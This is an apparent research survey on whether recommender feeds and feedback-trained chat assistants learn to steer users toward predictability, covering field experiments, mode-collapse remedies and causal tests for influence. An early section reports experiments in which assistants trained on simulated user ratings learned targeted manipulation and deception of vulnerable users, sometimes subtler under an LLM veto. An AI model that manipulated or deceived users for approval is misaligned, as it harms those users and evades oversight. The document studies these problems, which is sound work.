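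### Fixed text and users who respond

Pretraining and supervised tuning score a model's predictions against the next word of a text. The text is fixed, so the model cannot lower its loss by influencing what that word will be. This training therefore gives it no incentive to make its targets predictable.

Conversations are different because an assistant's reply affects what the user writes and does next. If training rewards that reply based on feedback from later turns, as long-horizon training rewards a recommendation based on later clicks, then changing the user can increase the reward.

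Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what assistants learn from user feedback. They used reinforcement learning with simulated users. A language model played the users and rated each reply on a ten-point scale from the user's point of view. In one setting, users asked for advice about an action, and another model predicted whether the user would go on to do something harmful.

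After training, the share of conversations with manipulation, deception or similar behaviour rose sharply, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to it. The assistant could target those users and behave normally with everyone else, so an average over all conversations might not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues also tried using another language model to veto bad conversations during training, but this did not always work and sometimes encouraged subtler manipulation.

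These experiments show that training can reveal an incentive to influence users when users supply the reward. Both the users and the judges were language models, so the experiments are weaker evidence of how often real people would reward such behaviour. The incentive was to gain approval, as it was to gain clicks in the simulations of political news. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, describes the problem as an incentive to get positive feedback by any available means. Manipulation may make a user easier to predict, but the assistant would gain just as much from a user who gave equally high ratings for unpredictable reasons.

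An assistant would have an incentive to make users more predictable if developers scored it on how well it forecast the user's next message and credited its earlier replies for later accuracy. It could then raise its score by asking yes-or-no questions. Scoring it on saved conversations would not create this incentive.

### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest remedy for mode collapse is verbalized sampling, which doesn't require changing the model. The user asks for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. If asked for one joke, it tells the same one every time, but if asked for five, it gives a typical list, which contains five different jokes.

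They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies. The scores below are averages across models, from 0 for identical answers to 100 for completely unrelated ones.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a plain list achieved 59 to 89 per cent of that gain. On a scale of 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at an average of 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems and stories, adding the probabilities made more difference than asking for a list.

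*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the acceptable answers to simple questions a model could produce, and found no advantage for verbalized sampling over a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93 per cent and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78 per cent. With a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 per cent. Asking for many answers therefore seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities, at least when the questions are simple.

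Rewording the prompt can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors using five alternative prompts, including one that addressed the model as a poet known for startling images. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the most effective prompts. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, and more answers were hard to classify.

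Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. When they switched off the Think models' step-by-step reasoning, the answers became less accurate but no more varied. This test was narrow, since they did not ask for lists or change the wording of the prompts. Still, a prompt can only bring out alternatives that a model has kept.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show how tuning can weaken that ability. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over the wishes of the group. The models soon took that side whenever nobody specified a view. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side on request, and often could no longer recognize which answer expressed it. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability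 and left the models' usual answers mostly unchanged.

### Changing what training rewards

Other remedies change the training objective. Slocum and colleagues point out that the KL penalty both keeps answers close to what the reference model would write and rewards variety. They give each effect its own weight, so a developer can increase variety without also tying the assistant more closely to the reference model.

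When the reference model gives two answers equally often, the tuned model's odds of giving the majority's choice are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/η, where η is the weight on variety. For an 80/20 preference, an η of 0.1 makes the model give the majority's choice 99.9999 per cent of the time, the same as ordinary tuning with a β of 0.1. An η of 0.2 still gives 99.9 per cent, and only an η of 1 reproduces the 80/20 split. Slocum and colleagues got the best results between these extremes, because quality fell when η was high. Matching the raters' exact proportions may not be desirable anyway, since some of their disagreement is noise.

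GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards. They set a threshold for a good answer and choose one good answer as the anchor, normally the one with the highest probability under the reference model. Every good answer y gets the anchor's reward plus β × log(π₀(anchor)/π₀(y)). The added term exactly cancels y's disadvantage in the formula. If jokes A and B are equally good and β is 0.2, adding 0.2 × log 1.5, or about 0.08, to B's reward turns the 60/40 split into 50/50.

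When the task was to write 1 or 2, many runs with this method came close to an even split. After a small chat model was trained with it on creative requests, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 4.0 before tuning and 3.9 after one ordinary method. However, the diversity of embeddings did not recover to the untuned model's level.

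Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the answer occurs in the current batch, which removes the advantage an answer gets from already being common. In a small grid world with four equally good destinations, ordinary training sent the agent to only one, while the corrected version reached all four nearly equally often. The correction makes an answer's probability proportional to its reward, so an answer with half the reward of another would appear half as often.

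*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that directly rewards different answers. A single model answers the same request six times under numbered roles, and each answer receives a bonus based on its distance from the most similar of the other five. Only answers above a quality threshold qualify, so the model cannot get the bonus with irrelevant text. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Its embedding diversity score was 0.48, against 0.27 for the best competing method, and its average score on general ability tests rose by 10 percentage points.

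The embedding score is close to what the method trains for, so the number of shades is more convincing evidence. The variety also depends on the numbered roles. Without them, the model returns to its standard behaviour. This is useful for factual questions, but a user who asks for a single answer may notice no difference.

### Fine-tuning to a target distribution

Some of the models varied too much, so more variety is not always better. Developers who know how the answers should be distributed can train a model on samples from that distribution. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on enough survey responses, the median collision ratio came close to 1 for every model on all three surveys. With human solutions to programming problems, the ratio moved towards 1 whether it had started above or below 1.

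Their theory explains why ordinary supervised tuning can do this. The collision probabilities of the model and the target differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, for instance, they differ by at most 0.1. Supervised tuning reduces this divergence, so a model that fits the data well enough must also have about the right amount of variety. The penalty in preference tuning also uses a KL divergence, but it measures distance from the reference model, which may already have the wrong proportions.

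By the same reasoning, a model trained on narrow data, such as the answers of two other models, will be as repetitive as they are if it imitates them perfectly. The developer therefore has to find or choose a distribution worth matching. Survey responses provide one, but for jokes and metaphors nobody has a reliable sample of what people would write without help from a language model.

Dierking and colleagues let developers choose how often each view should appear, for example in half of the answers for each side of a disagreement. Their method keeps the assistant close to those proportions while training it for a high reward. In theory, this changes only how often each view appears, and the relative frequencies of the best answers within each view stay the same as under ordinary tuning. An assistant could therefore present both sides equally often but still argue each side in nearly the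 same way every time.

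## Real platforms, where the cause is disputed

The studies of manipulation by news recommenders and chat assistants used simulated users, but the best-known claim of such manipulation is about real users. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that a feed trained to maximize clicks gets more of them by changing its users' preferences than by showing them what they already like, because it can more easily pick items that a predictable user will click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of such feeds.

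In this argument, the feed is rewarded for clicks, and making readers more predictable is a way to get them. Suppose a reader clicks on half of the political stories and half of the sports stories they see. No mix of the two can raise the click rate above 50 per cent. If the reader comes to click on 90 per cent of political stories and 10 per cent of sports stories, a feed that shows only politics gets a click rate of 90 per cent, and each click is easier to predict. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the feed no reward, so the argument works only where more predictable readers also click more.

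Russell's claim has four parts:

1. Feeds change people's preferences.
2. The change makes people more predictable.
3. Training rewards a feed for causing the change.
4. The feeds now in use learned to cause it because of that reward.

Each part could be true without the next. For example, a feed might change its users' opinions by promoting one political side without making those users any easier to predict.

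### Requests for evidence in 2021 and 2022

Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing feeds did. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and a feed could gain far more by showing people what they already want. Freitas-Groff also distinguished preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its next videos without any change in what they want.

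Freitas-Groff's question also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the replies under *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* offered little direct evidence. One commenter pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to manage notifications. Such a system could in theory have an incentive to change preferences, but the commenter noted that it was unclear from Facebook's paper whether a myopic method would have done as well.

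Another reply proposed a test: would training produce a feed with less extreme political content if such content did not make people's views more predictable? The commenter guessed that the feed would be the same, because extreme content also gets clicks immediately. The test is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation, which compares the policies that training would produce with and without influence on users.

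In 2022, a user of the forum LessWrong asked for evidence of much the same claim, and stressed the difference between a system that changes preferences to make them easier to predict and one that changes them as a by-product. One reply recommended two papers, the simulated news site by Krueger and colleagues and the simulation of preference shifts by Carroll and colleagues. Both show that training can favour systems that influence users, but not that this has happened on a real platform. Someone who had worked on product search reported that customers measurably change their behaviour as they adapt to a system. That is closer to field evidence, but the customers may only be learning how to use the search tool.

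### Experiments on feeds and opinions

Since then, several large experiments have tested whether feeds change people's political opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and recruited 8,883 people for four studies, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage. In the first three studies, participants watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some participants got two recommendations that matched the political side of the video they had just watched and two that opposed it, while others got three that matched and one that opposed.

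The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones. Opinions hardly moved, although the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions came from one minimum-wage study, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who began with a conservative video by 0.05.

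The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" idea. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and the escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates' opinions did differ depending on whether they watched a liberal or a conservative sequence, so the method could detect persuasion.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. In this group, 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those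 who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for existing users had no such effect. This may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, also found no effect on political attitudes.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm led new users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Switching the algorithm off did not lead people to unfollow such accounts. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can therefore miss its earlier effects. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

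This is the best evidence that a deployed feed changes opinions, but it only partly fits Russell's mechanism. The algorithm showed more conservative content to Democrats as well as to Republicans and independents, and it had no detectable effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. A feed that gained by pushing each user towards their own extreme should have made the two sides more hostile or more partisan, at least given enough time.

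Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the effect was equivalent to about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the parties.

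Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension gave each person either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives, such as one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. Over six months, the alternatives together reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered the study's index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations.

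### What these experiments cannot detect

A single session is too short to reveal a slow change. If each session moved opinions by 0.001 on Liu and colleagues' scale, their studies would not have detected it, but a hundred sessions would move opinions by 0.1 if the effects added up. A large effect on a few people could also go unnoticed. If 2 per cent of users moved by half the scale, the average would change by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also did not personalize recommendations to each user's history, which is how a real feed would identify the people it could most easily influence.

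The six-month experiment is less open to the first objection. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so they think they measured its lasting effect. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants' friends and favourite creators still responded to the platforms' ordinary rankings. Participants had also used these platforms before the study began, so it could not show how the ordinary rankings had already affected them.

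Longer studies would still not settle the cause, because Liu and colleagues chose the slant of their recommendations and Stray and colleagues chose the alternative rankings. If opinions change under a ranking that researchers designed, that shows people can be influenced, but not what a platform's training rewards. For the same reason, the small effects found on the imitation of YouTube do not refute the claim that training rewards influence.

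### Little evidence about predictability

The experiments by Liu, Gauthier and Stray and their colleagues measured opinions, engagement and what people saw or watched, but not how accurately anyone could forecast a participant's next choice. Someone whose opinions became more conservative, or whose feelings about the other party became warmer, could click either more or less predictably. Russell's remark that people with extreme views are easier to predict would link opinions to predictability, but it is a comparison between different people and does not show that someone who becomes more extreme also becomes more predictable.

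The closest field evidence comes from *Ensuring Ethical AI*, which analyses more than 50,000 Amazon users with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. The barrier rose over time. A person whose preferences are harder to change may well be easier to predict, but Barrier-to-Exit doesn't measure forecasting error, and the way the study calculated it makes the users a biased sample of Amazon's customers. Even if the rise is real, a mechanical feedback loop in which past purchases determine later recommendations could have caused it.

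### How far ahead deployed systems look

Several platforms have published details of what they train for, and some do look beyond the next click. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a system that the Chinese video app Kuaishou has put into full use. It learns to shorten the time before users return. If T₁ is the gap between the current session and the next one, T₂ the gap after that, and so on, the system minimizes

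T₁ + 0.95T₂ + 0.95²T₃ + …

A gap 14 sessions later still counts about half as much as the next gap. For someone who opens the app twice a day, 14 sessions is a week. The training also rewards watch time, likes and other immediate reactions.

The system influences which videos appear by weighting the predictions of eight separate models. These models predict immediate reactions, such as how long a user will watch or whether they will comment. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. The eight models can therefore be myopic even though the rule that combines them is not.

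Cai and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon helps, using a simulator based on real usage data. With a simplified version of the system, users returned after 2.00 days on average when training counted only the next gap between visits, and after 1.96 days when it also counted later gaps. A live test compared the full system with an automated search for good weights. The full system's users opened the app more often, and their lead grew to 0.45 per cent after about 100 days. We would expect the lead to grow if the system were gradually changing its users, but the system also kept learning during the test, so its recommendations may simply have improved.

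Other platforms use different horizons:

- A video service described in *RecoMind* (2025) trains on results within a session. In a test on 40 million users, people watched 15.8 per cent more videos for at least ten seconds than under a policy that looked only one step ahead.
- Pinterest, in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trains on whether people return to images they have saved, either on the same day or within a week.
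- Kuaishou also trains on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this raised average watch time by 0.13 per cent and weekly retention by 0.02 per cent.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) presents another such method, which trains on the discounted reward from a whole session, but the paper's evidence of a long-term gain comes from estimates based on logged data.

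Real platforms therefore use long-horizon training, and Carroll and colleagues argue that it gives a system a direct incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy. But a longer horizon can raise engagement in other ways. The video service may have gained by varying its videos so people did not get bored, and Pinterest by showing images that are useful for longer. As in the simulation of political news, these systems are rewarded for engagement, not for predictability itself.

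If polarizing people reliably increased use, rankings designed to reduce polarization should reduce the time people spend on platforms. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Northwestern University (2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky, in which more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Neither result rules out a reward for influence, but both make it harder to assume that the most engaging feed must be a polarizing one.

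### A/B tests that select for influence

A platform can also reward long-term influence without training any model on it. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a recommender to separate, randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the version with better results. Suppose version A gets 100 clicks per user every week. Version B shows more episodes of serials and gets 98 in the first week, but its users become attached to the serials, and its weekly clicks rise steadily to 106 by the eighth week. Over the eight weeks, B gets 816 clicks per user and A gets 800, so the company would keep B after an eight-week test even though it would have kept A after one week.

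Both versions may have trained only on immediate clicks. The company's choice gives B credit for the change in its users, as population-based training did for learners in the toy environments. The next version then has to beat B, so small changes could build up over many tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that YouTube improved one of its recommenders through a sequence of such tests, comparing each version with the one before.

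Part of this selection is automatic. The search that Cai and colleagues used for comparison is a common way to choose how much weight a feed gives each predicted reaction. It tries many sets of weights, keeps the best ones and generates new ones close to them. If the best are those with the highest retention, the search can select weights that change users, even though the feed combines only predictions of immediate reactions.

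The size of these tests weakens one of Freitas-Groff's objections. Pinterest's test ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group. If 60 per cent of users return, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.02 percentage points between the groups. A company could therefore keep one version over another because of a gain too small for any academic study to detect. The other objection still holds, because a version that is better at finding what people already want may gain much more than one that changes them.

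Nobody appears to have measured whether A/B tests select for influence in practice. Platforms report how much the winning versions raise clicks, watch time and retention. Another Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), tracks the number of daily, weekly and monthly users as well. A rise in any of these could come from changed preferences, better recommendations or both. To find out, a company would have to check whether the winning versions change users' preferences more than the losing ones.

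### Users who train their feeds

Even a change in clicks would not prove that preferences had changed, because users may click differently to influence the feed. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether users do this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Everyone listened to random songs in two five-minute sessions, so the song selection could not depend on the listener's behaviour.

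Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened. Cen and colleagues report that the first group used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as the second, although the averages they give, 11.7 and 6.4 songs, imply a ratio closer to 1.8. A third group, which was told neither, fell in between.

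Separately, half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general public's taste. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They also clicked more on controls that the instructions never mentioned, which suggests they were not just trying to please the researchers.

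The time these participants spent on each song also varied less from song to song. This may be partly because they spent less time per song on average, which leaves less room for variation. Still, one kind of behaviour became more uniform because of what people believed about an algorithm, even though no algorithm was learning from them. On a real platform, an observer could easily mistake such a change for the effect of a predictability incentive.

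In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of participants said that they adapt their behaviour to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some ignore things they like so that the service will not show them too many similar ones. A listener who enjoys jazz and pop equally but hides the pop will look like someone whose taste has narrowed to jazz. Such users choose partly to influence what they are shown later, whereas people in earlier simulations of algorithmic confounding always chose what seemed best to them from the list they saw.

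### Supported and untested parts of the claim

The first part of Russell's claim has reasonable support if "preferences" includes political opinions and the accounts people choose to follow. Experiments mostly find small effects, and the clearest one comes from a single platform in 2023. There is no good field evidence for the second part, that feeds make people more predictable.

The third part has indirect support. Some platforms train on behaviour days or weeks later, and many more choose between versions by their later results, so a feed that changed people in a profitable way could be rewarded for doing so. No platform has shown how much of its reward comes from such changes, or whether predictability contributes to them.

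The fourth part remains untested. Testing it would require something like the comparison the forum commenter proposed, between the actual feed and the feed the same training would have produced if changing people had brought no later reward.

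## Which tests and remedies separate the causes

The forum commenter's proposed comparison needs a second training run because the records of a single run fit several explanations. Suppose a listener's plays are 60 per cent jazz and 40 per cent folk in January, and 90 per cent jazz by December. A service that always forecasts jazz is now right 90 per cent of the time instead of 60. The same log could result if training rewarded the service for making plays predictable, if the service put jazz first because jazz had more clicks while the listener's taste stayed the same, or if a friend took the listener to jazz concerts.

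### What outcome data leave open

Several causes can act together. Suppose the share of jazz rises by 30 percentage points under a long-horizon recommender, but would have risen by 20 under a myopic one and by 5 under a random feed. The reward for later plays then accounts for 10 of the 30 points, the myopic recommender's ranking for 15, and everything else for 5. The log contains only the 30-point total. If the causes reinforce one another, the division also depends on the order in which a researcher removes them.

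The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. When Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from a base model and its tuned Think version, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who used only the first measure would conclude that tuning had made the stories more diverse.

Narrowing over time must also be compared with what happens without the system. In the shopping simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, for example, the rule for independent choices probably caused some of the narrowing.

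Collecting more data from the same system doesn't solve the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data from a performatively stable model agree with that model, but in general provide no information about how another model would perform in use. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) therefore separates measures of association from measures of what happens after an intervention and of what would have happened if a user had behaved differently.

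### Testing for influence

A recommender can steer people, or narrow their choices through feedback, only if its outputs influence them. Ordinary records are a poor test of whether they do, because a good predictor sorts people into groups that would have behaved differently anyway. Listeners who are predicted to play jazz will play more of it than other listeners, even if nobody sees the predictions.

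Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, therefore assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If a and b are the shares of yes outcomes in the two groups, they estimate that each group needs about

N = 3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

people for a conventional significance test. To tell 50 per cent from 55 takes about 770 people per group, and to tell 50 from 51 takes about 19,200. Even these numbers are low, because at that size the average result only just reaches the threshold and the test misses the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many people.

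They also used records from a fashion site that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section, but the effect was so small that they detected it in only 52 per cent of samples of 100,000. They found no effect in the women's section. A negative result can also mislead if a prediction attracts some people and repels others, because the two effects may cancel out in the totals.

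A related method tests whether predictions influence which cases arrive later. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) note that standard software can detect changes in data but not whether the model caused them. Their method divides cases into bands, gives every case in a band the same prediction, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If predictions cause the change, the mix of new cases should shift with the swaps. On artificial data with no such influence, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20 per cent of runs.

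Both methods test for influence, not for an incentive, so a system that gains nothing from its influence would give the same positive result as one that gains a great deal.

### Six interventions

Three links can connect a recommendation to what happens afterwards:

- Influence: the recommendation changes what the listener later plays.
- Return: those plays come back to the system, either as training data or as the history it reads before its next recommendation.
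- Credit: those plays count towards the score of the earlier recommendation, or towards the choice of which recommender to keep.

A predictability incentive requires influence and credit, while a mechanical feedback loop through people requires influence and return. Model collapse requires only return, because one model's text becomes the next model's target even if nobody reacts to it. Mode collapse requires none of the three, since narrow training examples or a reward for the answer itself can cause it.

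The table sets out what each cause predicts when a researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Intervention | Predictability incentive | Popularity bias and confounding | Model collapse | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the link from outputs to later targets and retrain | Steering stops | Narrowing from feedback stops; bias from sparse data remains | Stops if generated text stays out of training | No change |
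| Shorten the horizon, or stop selecting on later results | Steering weakens or stops | Little or no change | No change | No change |
| Hold tastes fixed | Steering of tastes stops; steering of choices can continue | Behaviour can still converge | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Stop retraining | The trained system can keep steering | No new bias enters through training | No further loss | Narrow answers remain |
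| Add fresh human data | Steering remains | Bias falls if recommendations did not shape the data | Loss slows or stops | Changes only if developers tune the model on the data |
| Change only the tuning reward | Changes only if the new reward alters credit for later targets | No change | No change | Variety can rise or fall |

Cutting the link to later targets removes both the incentive and the loop. If narrowing then disappears, influence on those targets was necessary for it, but either the incentive or the loop could be the cause. Changing only the horizon or the selection rule separates the two better, because people still react and their reactions still return to the system. Carroll and colleagues varied the horizon, and Krueger and colleagues varied the selection rule. In both simulations, some drift remained without the credit added by the longer horizon or the selection rule.

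A causal diagram can show in advance which incentives a shorter horizon will remove. *MONA* uses a theorem by which an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner can have an incentive to control any later state, while an agent trained by *MONA*'s method can have one to control only the state its action immediately produces and the rewards at that step. It can therefore still have an incentive to influence people's immediate reactions, which is why myopia didn't remove that incentive for the forecaster whose loss was measured after people had reacted.

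Stopping retraining is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. Kasirzadeh and Evans evaluated their political recommender after training had ended, and it continued to polarize users, including some who were not in its training. It was rewarded for clicks, but a policy that had learned to make people predictable could persist in the same way. A frozen recommender with no incentive to make people predictable may also continue to narrow what they see, because its recommendations still depend on each user's recent history. To fully stop users' behavior from affecting later recommendations, a researcher would have to freeze that history too.

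Changing the reward helps identify the cause of mode collapse only if the starting model and the training data stay the same. Karouzos and colleagues found that the same kind of reinforcement learning slightly raised average diversity in the Think version of a model and slightly lowered it in the Instruct version. On a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's.

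Simulations support the table's entries on shorter horizons and fixed tastes, and training experiments support the entries on fresh data for model collapse and on rewards for mode collapse. But the claims that fresh data do not stop steering and that a frozen system can keep steering for predictability are inferences from how the incentive works.

### Giving up results now for easier targets later

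Steering can also leave a trace in a system's individual choices. A system with credit for later results will sometimes pass over the output that would score best immediately. In the political simulation, for example, showing a right-wing article to the strongly left-wing user costs 0.30 expected clicks at first. An auditor with a good model of immediate clicks could calculate this for every recommendation:

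Cost = expected clicks on the best available item − expected clicks on the item shown

A myopic recommender with accurate estimates gives up no immediate clicks, however much it narrows its users' choices. A recommender that aims for later clicks gives up some immediate ones, mostly early in a session and with users whose behavior it can change.

A recommender that is still learning a user's tastes may also show items that will probably fail, because the reactions are informative. One way to distinguish this exploration from steering is to give the recommender an accurate record of the user's tastes from the start. It then has little left to learn about the user, so failed recommendations due to exploration should become less common. Steering should continue, as it does in the simplified version of the political simulation, where the best plan polarizes a user whose type the recommender already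 knows.

A matched comparison can test the same point. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, compares how often an agent takes a permitted action when it helps the agent and when it doesn't. If the agent takes the action more often when it helps, usefulness is probably driving the choice, because permission is the same in both settings. The centrist in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation was a rough control of this kind, since recommendations could not change that user's opinions, but the centrist also started with different tastes. A closer match would train one recommender on left-wing users who become polarized when shown opposing articles, and another on users who start with the same tastes but don't become polarized.

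Another check is to change the size of the later benefit. In Krueger and colleagues' test with two noisy targets, the shortcut has a net benefit only if σ², the variance it removes, is above about 0.25. If the experimenter lowers σ² from 1 to 0.2 and retrains the learner, one that took the shortcut for the later gain should stop, whereas one that only varies its predictions at random should behave as before.

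Exploration can be mistaken for investment in a less obvious way. Some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners, which explored by making occasional random moves, kept cooperating although they put no weight on the future, because the correlation between successive moves distorted their estimates. Choices that sacrifice immediate reward are therefore good evidence that a learner is credited for later results only once a researcher has ruled out such errors, for example with context swapping.

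Finding no choices that sacrifice immediate performance is only weak evidence against an incentive to make targets predictable. If two songs are equally likely to get a click, a recommender can choose the one that makes later plays more predictable and lose nothing. When people react before the loss is measured, steering can even improve the immediate score, as it did for the forecaster that published 85 per cent when the resulting chance was 74.5 per cent. In such cases, the sign to look for is a forecast that differs from the observed frequency in the direction that makes the outcome more certain.

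### Remedies for the wrong cause

Making a learner myopic cannot remove confounding if it is already myopic. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the recommenders had no reward for later clicks, and users still became more alike. Model collapse leaves even less for myopia to remove, because each model in the chain only learns to predict a fixed text.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a partial form of myopia, which they haven't tested. Several models would jointly choose recommendations, each representing a different group, such as users or creators, and all except the users' model would use reinforcement learning. The users' model would then get no reward for raising a user's later clicks, but a model trained to build a creator's audience could still be rewarded for changing users' tastes in that creator's favour. The users' model could also still treat the effect of earlier recommendations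 as taste.

Fresh data do not remove a reward for steering, and they may make steering more effective. In the forecasting example, the undisturbed chance was 0.70 and the true feedback was 0.3. If the learner wrongly believes that the feedback is only 0.1, its best forecast is 0.725, less than two percentage points above the resulting chance. New data on how people react to different forecasts would correct that belief, and the learner would then publish 0.85, more than ten points above the resulting chance. These results follow from the formula, but no experiment described here has varied the amount of fresh data to see whether steering increases.

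Carroll and colleagues' work shows that a recommender can learn to shift users' tastes from records of past choices, without interacting with the users. They trained one long-horizon recommender, without a penalty, entirely on their learned model of users. On the simulated users, it scored 6.40 by current preferences but −1.24 by initial ones. A recommender trained directly on those users scored −0.08 by initial preferences.

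Random exposure presents a similar problem. It helps correct confounding, but a long-horizon learner can also use the resulting data to learn how people change after seeing something they would not normally see. A service could reduce this risk by using random exposures only to estimate immediate clicks and keeping them out of any training that gives credit for later clicks. Both the risk and the precaution are inferences that nobody appears to have tested in a recommender.

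A diversity bonus can hide steering or even reward it. In the simplified political simulation, the polarizing plan shows seven right-wing articles and 23 left-wing ones. Two recommendations drawn at random from that session (with replacement) come from different sources 36 per cent of the time. The figure is zero for a recommender that shows only left-wing articles. A bonus based on this measure would therefore favour the polarizing plan, which hardens the user's opinions. This is a calculation from the simulation's rules, and Kasirzadeh and Evans did not test such a bonus. In language models, a bonus for varied wording could have a similar weakness, given how far wording and meaning diverged in the stories that Karouzos and colleagues measured.

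Skobelev and colleagues showed experimentally that training on human data can correct mode collapse. Later training on a reward can undo the correction. In the typicality bias example, a reward only 0.2 higher for one joke turned a 60/40 split into 92/8, and it would do the same to a split learned from human answers. The order of the two training stages therefore matters as much as the quality of the human data.

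### Weak learners and live platforms

A test may find no steering because the learner was too weak. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, only fairly accurate recommenders showed the extra drift. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy. A neural network, like those in commercial systems, might have settled on a harmless policy even though a manipulative one would have earned more reward.

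A safe result from a small model is therefore poor evidence about a larger one trained the same way. Developers could repeat the horizon comparison at several sizes and see whether the gap between the long-horizon and myopic versions grows. They would need a myopic version at every size, because larger models also predict better without steering anyone.

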